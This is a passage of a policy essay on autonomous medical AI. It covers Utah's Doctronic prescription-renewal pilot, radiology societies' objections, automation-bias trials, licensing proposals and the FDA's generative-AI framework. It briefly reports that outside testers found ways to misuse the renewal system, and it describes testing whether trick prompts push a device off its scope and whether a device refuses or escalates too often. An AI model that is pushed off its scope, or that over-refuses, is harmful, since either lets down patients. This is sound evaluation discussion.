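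The agreement allows the software to renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs, from vitamin E to blood thinners, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance. A patient proves her identity and submits a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs. The patient then answers questions about the reason for the drug, how well it works, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether she has had the appropriate lab tests. If everything fits the software's guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy.

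Otherwise the AI must escalate the case to a physician. The triggers include conflicting information, clinical complexity, signs of a complication, and a more recent prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back for review.

Autonomy increases in three phases. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients after the pharmacy receives them. From then on, they review a sample of 5% to 10% each month. Nonalgorithmic says the 250- and 1,000-patient limits apply to each group of medicines rather than to the whole pilot, which would make the period of full review much longer.

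The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused because a physician was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a reasonable defense of the first phase, but it did not address the board's concern about what would happen once physicians no longer approved every renewal.

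### What the renewal software cannot see

Renewing a prescription may be a less bounded task than it looks, because the decision may depend on much of the patient's recent medical history. Someone has already chosen the drug and the dose, but the patient may have changed since then. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a problem with the medicine.

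The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledged that a dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected but does not reliably show failing kidneys, low blood pressure or a recent pregnancy, which a full health record might. The office accepted that such gaps matter most in the care of chronic disease, which the pilot covers. But it argued that ordinary renewals often rely on limited information too. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file, and telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients whose records they have never seen. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement for health records could exclude many of them. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, without requiring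 either.

The office based its reassurance largely on the drug list, which it said already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed requiring current lab results on file for patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. All four drugs were on the original list. The proposals would make the pilot safer, but they also show that its original limits included risky cases.

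Escalation rules cannot fully correct for missing information. As Jaiswal and colleagues write in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A patient who does not know that her kidneys are failing may answer every question honestly and still get a prescription renewal that a doctor with her lab results would refuse.

Doctronic's original terms also fell short of the liability that Abràmoff and his coauthors expect of an autonomous system's creator. The company carries malpractice insurance, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

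### Results so far

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

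After five months, the software had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians had agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, physicians would disagree with about 65 of the 720 renewals recommended in 1,000 cases. Some of those disagreements may reflect ordinary differences of opinion. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, and that the software generally erred toward caution. However, the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

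Journalists later obtained data that Doctronic had given the state. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Physicians flagged safety concerns in 13 of the renewals they reviewed, with both reviewers disagreeing with the AI. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number reviewed. Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its results for the state.

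Agreement with physicians is also a limited measure of safety. If the reviewers see only the patient's answers and the dispensing record, they may approve the same unsafe renewal as the software. Following patients after their renewals would reveal more, especially if the state compared them with patients who renewed through a doctor's office.

### Uncertain heartbeats and normal X-rays

Two other devices help separate the conditions. Apple's ECG app, which the FDA authorized in September 2018, uses a watch to record the heart's electrical activity and check for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The app can also report a normal rhythm or an "inconclusive" result, which may mean a poor recording or a rhythm that it does not classify. It can therefore abstain, much as IDx-DR does. But the user is a consumer, often alone at home, and no clinic is responsible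 for arranging follow-up. Apple advises users to talk to a doctor, and each user decides whether to do so.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a European CE mark in 2022. It issues a final report on a chest X-ray only if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. Every other image goes to a radiologist, as it would have without the software, so a false alarm does the patient almost no harm. The serious errors are misses, in which the software reports an X-ray as normal when it shows disease and no radiologist looks at it.

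ChestLink therefore fits the template poorly. It abstains readily and its false positives are nearly harmless, but neither feature protects the patients it wrongly clears. A patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears should at least have another test in a year. A patient who has a chest X-ray for a cough may have no second X-ray planned, and pneumonia or lung cancer may need prompt treatment. "Normal" is also a broader finding than it seems, because the software must rule out every important abnormality on the image.

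### How the four devices compare

In the table, a false positive for the two devices that affect treatment means the patient received treatment they should not have. For ChestLink, it means the software sent a normal X-ray to a radiologist.

| Condition | UpDoc | Doctronic in Utah | Apple's ECG app | ChestLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded question | Met: the next insulin dose under one patient's plan | Partly met: only renewals, but for many drugs and diseases | Met: signs of atrial fibrillation in one recording | Partly met: one type of image, but many possible abnormalities |
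| Refer-or-rescreen output | Not met: it gives dosing instructions | Not met: it renews drugs, though it refers some cases | Partly met: it informs the user, who must arrange care | Partly met: it refers doubtful images but closes the other cases |
| Abstention on poor input | Unclear: the plan has safety protocols, but the FDA describes no rule for unreliable answers | Partly met: it escalates conflicts, but only those it can detect | Met: it can answer "inconclusive" | Met: uncertain images go to a radiologist |
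| Low harm from false positives | Not met: too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar | Depends on the drug: low for many, high for blood thinners | Mostly met: worry and an unnecessary visit | Met: a radiologist reads the image as usual |

None of the four meets every condition. The template fits best where software sorts patients and a clinician then examines those who may be ill. It fits less well where one output ends the patient's care, as with ChestLink, and worst where the software itself acts.

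### When a device acts instead of referring

Both of IDx-DR's messages lead to another examination, but an insulin instruction or a renewed prescription leads to a patient taking a drug. If that instruction or prescription is wrong, harm can begin before anyone looks at the case again.

Refusing to decide also becomes less safe when the task is renewing prescriptions. When IDx-DR rejects a photograph, the patient can usually wait for an appointment without much risk. A patient whose renewal stalls may run out of medicine, and for some drugs a gap in treatment is dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A renewal system therefore needs a rule for when to call a physician, and a physician who can respond before the patient's supply runs out.

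Defenders of the template could replace the refer-or-rescreen condition with a looser one that lets software act within limits a clinician has set for that patient, if someone can detect and reverse a mistake before it does serious harm. UpDoc fits this version fairly well, because the provider chooses the maximum dose and the safety rules, and frequent glucose readings can reveal a bad adjustment. Doctronic fits it less well. The original prescriber chose the drug but not the rules the software uses to decide whether to continue it, and a 90-day renewal may pass without a blood test or an appointment. The looser condition is sensible, but a software mistake could then directly give a patient the wrong treatment, which IDx-DR's mistakes cannot do.

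The template also depends on regulators waiting for evidence from one task before they allow the next. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, considers most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot low risk. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she warns of "scope creep", in which approval of one use quickly leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended. Utah had by then allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October the state authorized an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case.

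The acne pilot follows the template in one respect, since the new task starts with full human review. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state also brought in outside evaluators for its new pilots. But volunteers were still checking the results of the first pilot a month later. Utah had moved from renewing prescriptions to starting them before it had independent evidence that the renewals were safe.

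## The view that a clinician should still check the result

Defenders of the template would let software decide alone when its task is narrow and someone can correct its mistakes. Radiologists' professional societies have argued since 2020 that medical imaging needs stronger protection, including a doctor who interprets the images. Their argument concerns X-rays and other scans, but most of it also applies to retinal photographs.

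### The radiologists' letter

In February 2020 the FDA held a workshop on AI in medical imaging, where several developers suggested ways to authorize software that would declare a scan normal or rule out a critical disease without a radiologist. Howard Fleishon, chair of the American College of Radiology (ACR), and Bruce Haffty, chair of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), responded in June with a joint letter asking the agency to wait, as Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

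Fleishon and Haffty doubted that an algorithm tested in one hospital would work as well in another. Hospitals use different scanners and settings, and considerable research had found that algorithms often perform poorly across varied groups of patients. According to Oakes's *Radiologists to FDA* (2020), they wanted developers to test each algorithm on data from many sites and to state on the label which equipment it works with.

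The FDA had dealt with part of this problem by authorizing IDx-DR for a single camera, but patients also vary. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, a pilot study in Oslo, compared EyeArt with a team of human graders. For retinopathy that needed referral, EyeArt's sensitivity was 89.7% and its specificity was 83.0%. The same researchers had earlier measured 100% for both in a group of minority women. Small samples and different graders may explain some of the gap, but limiting a system to a narrow question does not guarantee the same accuracy in every clinic.

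Fleishon and Haffty also argued in their letter that software could not replace a physician until it matched what radiologists do beyond answering the question on the order form. Radiologists take account of context and notice secondary findings, such as a suspicious spot on the lung in a scan for broken ribs. IDx-DR is not designed to do this, since it screens for only one eye disease.

They also thought testing and surveillance were too weak, because there was no clear way to make sure an algorithm stayed accurate over the years. They advised the FDA to wait until AI that works under supervision was in wider use and had a documented safety record. For algorithms that keep learning after release, they doubted the agency could ensure safety without a physician's oversight "during each use". This doubt does not apply to IDx-DR, because its algorithm is locked.

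Yet the two chairs did not reject autonomy altogether. They thought an excellent first use would be software that looks for undiagnosed chronic disease in scans taken for another reason. A scan after a car accident, for example, might show emphysema, a fatty liver or osteoporosis. Radiologists often notice such conditions, but the finding may stay in the report and never reach the patient's list of medical problems. Software could measure the disease and send the result directly to the patient's care team.

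In this proposal, the radiologist still reads the scan for its original purpose, so if the software misses the emphysema, the patient is usually no worse off than without it. The societies' strongest objection therefore applies to software that removes a human reading the patient would otherwise have had. By that standard too, the case for IDx-DR depends on whether the patient would otherwise have had an exam.

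### The same objections in 2026

The societies returned to these arguments when the AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA in October 2025 about software that helps radiologists detect, diagnose or prioritize disease. The petition would have let a company that already had one clearance for such software sell certain later products without 510(k) review, if it monitored them and sold them only to sites that trained their users.

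RSNA (2026) opposed the exemption. It warned that failures of radiology AI "may be silent", because a missed finding does not look like a malfunction. Many practices had reported that AI models performed worse than expected on their own patients, and systems for monitoring devices after release were underdeveloped. The FDA had earlier relied on algorithms being locked, but RSNA argued that a locked algorithm can become less safe as patients and equipment change. It wanted the FDA to require plans for controlled updates, like the one the agency approved for UpDoc.

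ACR (2026) proposed conditions in case the FDA granted the petition, rather than asking the agency to reject it outright. Among them, the main users at each site should be able to interpret the images without the software, and each site should join an independent national registry that compares its results with those of other sites. ACR has an interest here, since it runs such a registry and represents radiologists. Its members also worried that less FDA review would leave medical practices to check the devices themselves, which insurers do not pay for and small practices may be unable to do.

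The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. According to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency agreed with the societies that clearance of one device does not show that a company can develop the next one properly. The agency cited its review of all the devices it had cleared under one product code over several years. It had put every one of those applications on hold, for reasons that included problems with performance testing or results, even though many of the companies had earlier authorizations. A regulator that expands autonomy one task at a time would therefore need new evidence for every task.

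The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong. Clinicians may not learn a patient's true condition until after the misdiagnosis, and in breast screening a radiologist often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. These difficulties were a reason to keep FDA review, but they also mean that a radiologist relied on to catch the software's mistakes may not notice them.

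Medical groups also disagree with developers about who should answer for errors. The FDA received more than 500 comments on its 2026 discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care providers asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

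Abràmoff and his coauthors proposed that the creator of an autonomous AI accept liability for it. This rule is harder to apply when a doctor must approve each result, because the creator can blame the doctor for approving a wrong one. A doctor who shares the blame has good reason to read every image independently, but that uses up the time the software was supposed to save.

### Little evidence on patient outcomes

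Keane and Topol asked whether patients who use AI diagnostic systems keep their vision. For most medical AI, nobody has published an answer to the equivalent question. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They searched PubMed for papers on each device, using terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also looked for publications from trials whose registration numbers appeared in the FDA's device summaries.

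| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial results published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on a patient-centered outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

A trial counted as measuring a patient-centered outcome only if its main measure was something patients themselves would notice, such as death, a stroke, disability or quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another indirect indicator. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, but the researchers found only three registered trials in that field.

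The number of devices with outcome evidence is probably higher than three, because the researchers could not open all of the FDA's summaries and did not systematically search for unregistered studies. Their definition is also strict and would probably exclude a trial like ACCESS, which measured how many young people completed an eye exam. They also did not count other medical devices in the same way, so the review cannot show that AI devices are unusually poorly tested. Still, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also found few trials, with a randomized trial reported for only six of 691 devices cleared through 2023.

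The review supports the societies' complaint about weak testing but gives less support to their remedy. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not separate autonomous devices from those that assist a clinician. Most of the 1,357 devices are presumably assistive, since the FDA has authorized few autonomous systems. Patients whose doctors check the software's output are therefore relying on products with the same lack of outcome evidence.

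### What a clinician's check adds

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested two ways of working with a customized version of GPT-4 in a 2026 randomized trial with 70 clinicians, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The AI gave its opinion on the case either before or after the clinician, and it also produced a synthesis. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% when they used conventional resources, according to a summary of the trial.

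The AI clearly helped the clinicians in the trial, but *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions that reviews this research, notes that the collaboration was not shown to be better than AI alone. Two earlier trials by Goh and colleagues had similar results. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the other, physicians with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

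A safety check matters when the AI is wrong, and an average score can hide what happens in those cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports results separately for cases in which the AI's prediction was wrong. Physicians and other clinicians diagnosed 63% of these cases correctly by themselves, but only 53% when they saw the AI's prediction. This decline is an example of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when there is evidence against it. It was about the same for people with and without experience of AI.

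The same numbers are also the best argument for a human check. The AI was wrong in all of these cases, so it would have scored zero without review. Clinicians rejected its mistake about half the time. Their review was less useful here than an independent diagnosis, but much better than no review.

Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in which physicians could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases and were free to reject them. Its registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, lists 44 enrolled physicians registered in Pakistan, all trained to use such tools. One group received only correct suggestions, and the other received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The newsletter AI-Rx reports an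 average accuracy of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may have arisen because the second group had less good advice, not because the bad advice misled them.

Expertise may offer more protection against AI errors, though the evidence conflicts. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation published in October 2026, radiology residents assessed cases with either a correct or a deliberately wrong AI estimate of cancer risk. They chose the right next step in 84.0% of assessments with the correct estimate and 67.3% with the wrong one. Early-stage residents were much less accurate with the wrong estimate, while advanced residents were about as accurate with either.

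An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found that even experts deferred to suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with these suggestions. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system, as a usually correct program would in practice.

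### When review improves on the software alone

Whether a check improves accuracy depends on how many mistakes the reviewer corrects and how many new ones the reviewer introduces. Suppose the software is right in a fraction *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its mistakes but wrongly overturns a fraction *w* of its correct answers. The accuracy after review is

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

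This is higher than the software's own accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*. In the 2025 study, clinicians rejected 53% of the AI's mistakes. With that value for *c* and software that is 90% accurate, review helps as long as the clinician wrongly overturns fewer than about 6% of the software's correct answers. If the software is 98% accurate, the limit is about 1%. The limit falls because more accurate software leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers that a reviewer could overturn. This may be why adding a clinician has not clearly improved on AI alone.

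The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but in eye screening a missed case is usually worse than an unnecessary referral. Positive IDx-DR results already lead to a referral, so there would also be little sense in reviewing them. In the IDx-DR trial, reviewing only the negative results would have meant reading the photographs of 581 people to find 25 missed cases. If the readers had found half of those cases, they would have read about 46 patients' photographs for each extra case. If they had also wrongly overturned 5% of the correct negatives, another 28 people would have been referred unnecessarily.

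A health system might reasonably accept that trade if it has enough readers. But the result could be less favorable, because the trial's reading center used images that covered more of the retina than the software's photographs did. Some of the missed disease may not have been visible in those photographs, in which case no reader could have found it.

The experiments may also understate what a clinician contributes. *Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 article in a radiology journal, argues for AI "teammates" instead of AI doctors. It points out that Google's AMIE system outperformed primary care physicians in text conversations that involved no real patients. A doctor who meets a patient may notice breathlessness or confusion that nobody has typed into a case description. This is the letter's argument about context, which studies of written cases cannot test well. The argument matters less in retinal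 screening, where a remote reader has little more information than the software.

### When the alternative is no exam

Supporters of autonomy reply that many patients have no doctor available to check the software's result, so their realistic alternative is often no exam at all. The legal scholar Nicholson Price, whose work is summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), similarly argues that software is of little use where doctors are scarce if it can work only under a doctor's supervision. Price therefore wants regulators to test how well medical AI performs with minimal oversight, so that it can eventually be used in those places.

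A less accurate test can find more disease than a perfect exam if it reaches more people. Among 100 people with more than mild retinopathy, a perfect exam that reaches 50 finds 50 cases, while a test with 87% sensitivity that reaches 60 finds about 52. This advantage is real only if the software reaches people who would otherwise have gone unscreened, and if those who test positive then get treatment.

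The comparison also leaves out the older practice of sending photographs taken in primary care to a human reader, which keeps the clinician's check without requiring a visit to an eye doctor. But readers cost money, and the office may lose touch with the patient while waiting for a result.

The argument from access is weaker for most of the radiology software that Fleishon and Haffty had in mind. A patient who has had an X-ray at a hospital has already reached medical care, and a radiologist would normally read the image, so removing the radiologist does not give the patient access to anything new. It could shorten the wait, though, and a long enough wait can be as harmful as a missed diagnosis. Harrison.ai, in *Closing the AI innovation gap*, cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. The company sells software that would help fill the gap, and 42,000 is the top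 of the projected range, but even half that shortage would make it harder to insist that a radiologist read every scan.

Price suggests that experts could spot-check a product once it is on the market. A clinic network using IDx-DR could send a random sample of negative results to human readers who do not know the software's conclusion, which would avoid the deference seen in the experiments. If the software missed disease at the same rate as in its trial, about 4% of negative results would be wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain roughly 20 missed cases. That would be enough to reveal a serious loss of accuracy among the network's own patients, but it would not protect patients outside the sample.

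## The view that broad systems should be licensed by tested competence

Defenders of the template avoid broad systems, and the radiologists' societies want a doctor to supervise such systems. Other physicians and health policy researchers think a broad system could earn independence much as a doctor does. Examiners would test its knowledge and safety behavior, clinicians would supervise its work with its first patients, and a licensing body would periodically retest it. The FDA calls its version a competency-based approach and asked for public comment on it in August 2026.

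### Why a narrow task may be unnecessary

Examiners test new doctors on a sample of cases rather than every combination of disease, age, drug and circumstance, and senior doctors supervise them for several years. From this, they infer that a doctor will handle most other cases safely and ask for help with the rest. If that inference is good enough for people, software might not need to be limited to a bounded question either.

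Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard argued along these lines in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 about generative AI, which composes its answers instead of choosing from a fixed set. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that they consider it infeasible to evaluate every possible interaction with such a tool before sale. A regulator that demanded this would keep broad systems out of independent use however well they performed. The FDA accepts part of the premise, writing that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI, as quoted by Digital Health Insights.

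Narrow devices also leave a gap that adding more of them would not fill. A patient with diabetes who comes for eye screening has a specific question, but when a patient is tired and losing weight, someone has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, which a collection of narrow devices cannot do.

Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, bases the case on the shortage of doctors. In an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, he says that AI can help a country's existing clinicians do more, but that the number of clinicians limits the gain. In his view, only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision would add capacity.

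Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and coauthors went further in *JAMA* in August 2026. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some real medical tasks by 2030, and argue that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that physicians must be in the loop today, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Whyte's example involves hands-on care, while Emanuel and coauthors were writing about cognitive tasks. The trials of clinicians working with AI give their argument some support, but mostly used written cases.

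### What a license would involve

Bergman, Emanuel and Robert Wachter published the most detailed proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman's example is a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians. An AI model would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exams. This standard is stricter than the rule for people, about half of whom score below the median.

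The model would then work in the clinic while clinicians supervised it and reviewed its cases, as new doctors do in residency. If it did well enough over a set number of patients, it would receive a license for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. It would hand a case to a human if the case looked serious or fell outside its scope. The license would last one or two years, and monitoring would continue throughout.

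Patel and Blumenthal also propose exams, supervised practice and recertification, but leave open who would run them. Either the FDA or a new public-private board with the power to certify and decertify could do so. They call their proposal an oversight mechanism rather than "a regulatory scheme." Patel's employer develops generative AI and would benefit from a workable route to market.

Oscar Freyer and colleagues at TU Dresden are more cautious. In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, they discussed qualifying AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps toward a goal) like medical professionals, but only as a long-term option. According to TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025), they consider other routes more realistic, such as voluntary pathways in which regulators rely on data from real use and update their requirements as they learn. A company that misused such a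 pathway would have to return to the ordinary one.

Bressman, Shachar and Stern made an earlier licensing proposal in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). They observed that the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. A generative product is harder to fit into that system because, as Penn LDI explains, one company may build the underlying model, another may adapt it, and others may add plug-ins, with no clear accountability among them.

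### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA cites the papers by Bergman, Patel, Freyer and their coauthors in its discussion paper of August 18, 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states on the paper's web page that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose policy changes. The agency asked 26 questions and took comments until October 19.

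It starts by sorting software functions on a grid, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes in detail. One axis measures how independently a function acts:

- It gives information without pointing to an action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
- It directs the user toward an action, such as seeking emergency care.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
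- It acts with full autonomy.

The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A function's position on the grid would determine the evidence required, whether or not the function used a language model.

Advice on using hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, but advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

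"Autonomous" here describes software that acts alone, so the label would not fit IDx-DR, whose recommendations would probably count as directing an action. Doctronic's prescription renewals would count as acting.

The FDA would judge how directive a function is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make the function rank as less directive. It would also assess whole conversations, because a chat can drift from general information into telling a patient what to do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that functions for patients may need tighter controls than functions for clinicians, since patients are less able to recognize an error.

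### Ten elements of competence

Companies would next benchmark the device on large numbers of standardized tests without patients. The FDA suggests ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger and escalating | How quickly the device escalates as a case worsens, and whether it escalates too little or too much |
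| Safety | Keeping to its scope | Whether trick prompts, emotional pressure or long conversations push it off its task, and whether it refuses too often |
| Safety | Judging its own uncertainty | Whether it defers to a clinician or shows false confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
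| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and no settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear and considerate language that does not pressure patients or encourage blind trust |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Consistent answers when testers repeat, reword or reorder the input |
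| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic skills | Acting in several steps | Safe planning, noticing when a tool fails, and human checkpoints before irreversible actions |

Companies would have to test the finished device, because instructions and safeguards added to a language model can change how it behaves. They would set the passing criteria in advance, and the people judging the answers would have to be independent of both the device company and the model's developer. Another language model could judge the answers if it were equally independent.

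The FDA is also considering benchmarks that many companies would share. These would let reviewers compare products, but the agency notes that with public tests, a model may have seen the questions during training, the best models may all score near the top, and the cases may not resemble a clinic's patients.

### Clinical confirmation

A device can pass such tests and still fail with patients, who leave out facts, misread answers or ignore advice. The FDA therefore suggests five ways to confirm performance, in rising order of rigor and of exposure to patients:

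1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the device on data from past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device processes current cases, but the people providing care do not see its output.
3. In standardized patient interactions, trained actors play patients, as they do in medical school exams.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's work on real cases.
5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial, researchers follow patients as the device is used in their care.

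The trial of IDx-DR belongs to the last group. The FDA suggests that a generative device might not need a prospective study in every case, so a broad system could reach patients with less prospective evidence than IDx-DR had. Because the agency would set the requirement by risk, this is reasonable for advice about poison ivy. But a shadow deployment of software that adjusts heart drugs by itself would show only what the software recommended, not what happened to patients who followed the recommendation.

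### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks if companies monitor their devices more closely after sale. A company could periodically repeat the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance. A modified device would go through the same tests again.

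Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly favors requiring less study before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the software in one group of patients and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Monitoring is especially important for a device built on another company's language model, because that company may update the model without involving the device maker.

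But patients would bear the extra uncertainty until monitoring found a problem, and monitoring can miss problems. A reviewer who reads a reassuring conversation may not recognize a misdiagnosis unless someone finds out what happened to the patient, a difficulty the FDA also saw with radiology software. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points to existing FDA guidance that offers a similar trade by letting data collected after sale fill some gaps in the evidence. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, has found the agency reluctant to use it.

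### What remains of the four conditions

The discussion paper has a counterpart for each of the four conditions behind the IDx-DR decision, but most of these counterparts are behaviors to test rather than limits built into the device.

| Condition | IDx-DR | Counterpart in the discussion paper |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded question | The software can report on only one disease threshold | The device keeps to its stated scope even when users push it |
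| Refer-or-rescreen output | Two messages, neither of which starts treatment | The device may act, but greater independence requires more evidence, and it must escalate danger |
| Abstention on poor images | A separate algorithm rejects inadequate photographs | The device recognizes uncertainty and defers to a clinician |
| Low harm from false positives | A false alarm leads to an exam that doctors already recommend | Testers count excessive escalation and refusal as failures |

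The requirement of a bounded question changes most for broad systems. IDx-DR cannot give an opinion on glaucoma because it has no output for it. A language model can discuss almost anything, so a company can show only that the model rarely leaves its scope under the conditions tested. This evidence can be strong, but a new trick prompt or an unusually long conversation may still lead the model outside its scope.

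Deferral is also harder for a broad system. IDx-DR separately checks whether a photograph is clear enough, which is simpler than finding disease in it. A broad system has to detect that a patient's history is incomplete or that its own knowledge is out of date, often using the same model that produced the answer.

The FDA treats false alarms more strictly than it did in 2018. A healthy person whom a chatbot sends to an emergency department makes a visit that was not already due, and the agency would count sending everyone there as harm. A system therefore could not earn a good safety score by escalating every case, even though it would never miss an emergency.

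The intended use also survives, however broad the skills of the model inside the device.

### ADVOCATE: an autonomous agent for heart failure

The federal Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is paying companies to develop an agent of this kind through its ADVOCATE program, and it announced the teams in September 2026. The four-year program has a budget of $62.7 million and aims to produce the first FDA-authorized AI agent that provides some cardiovascular care autonomously. ARPA-H points out that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

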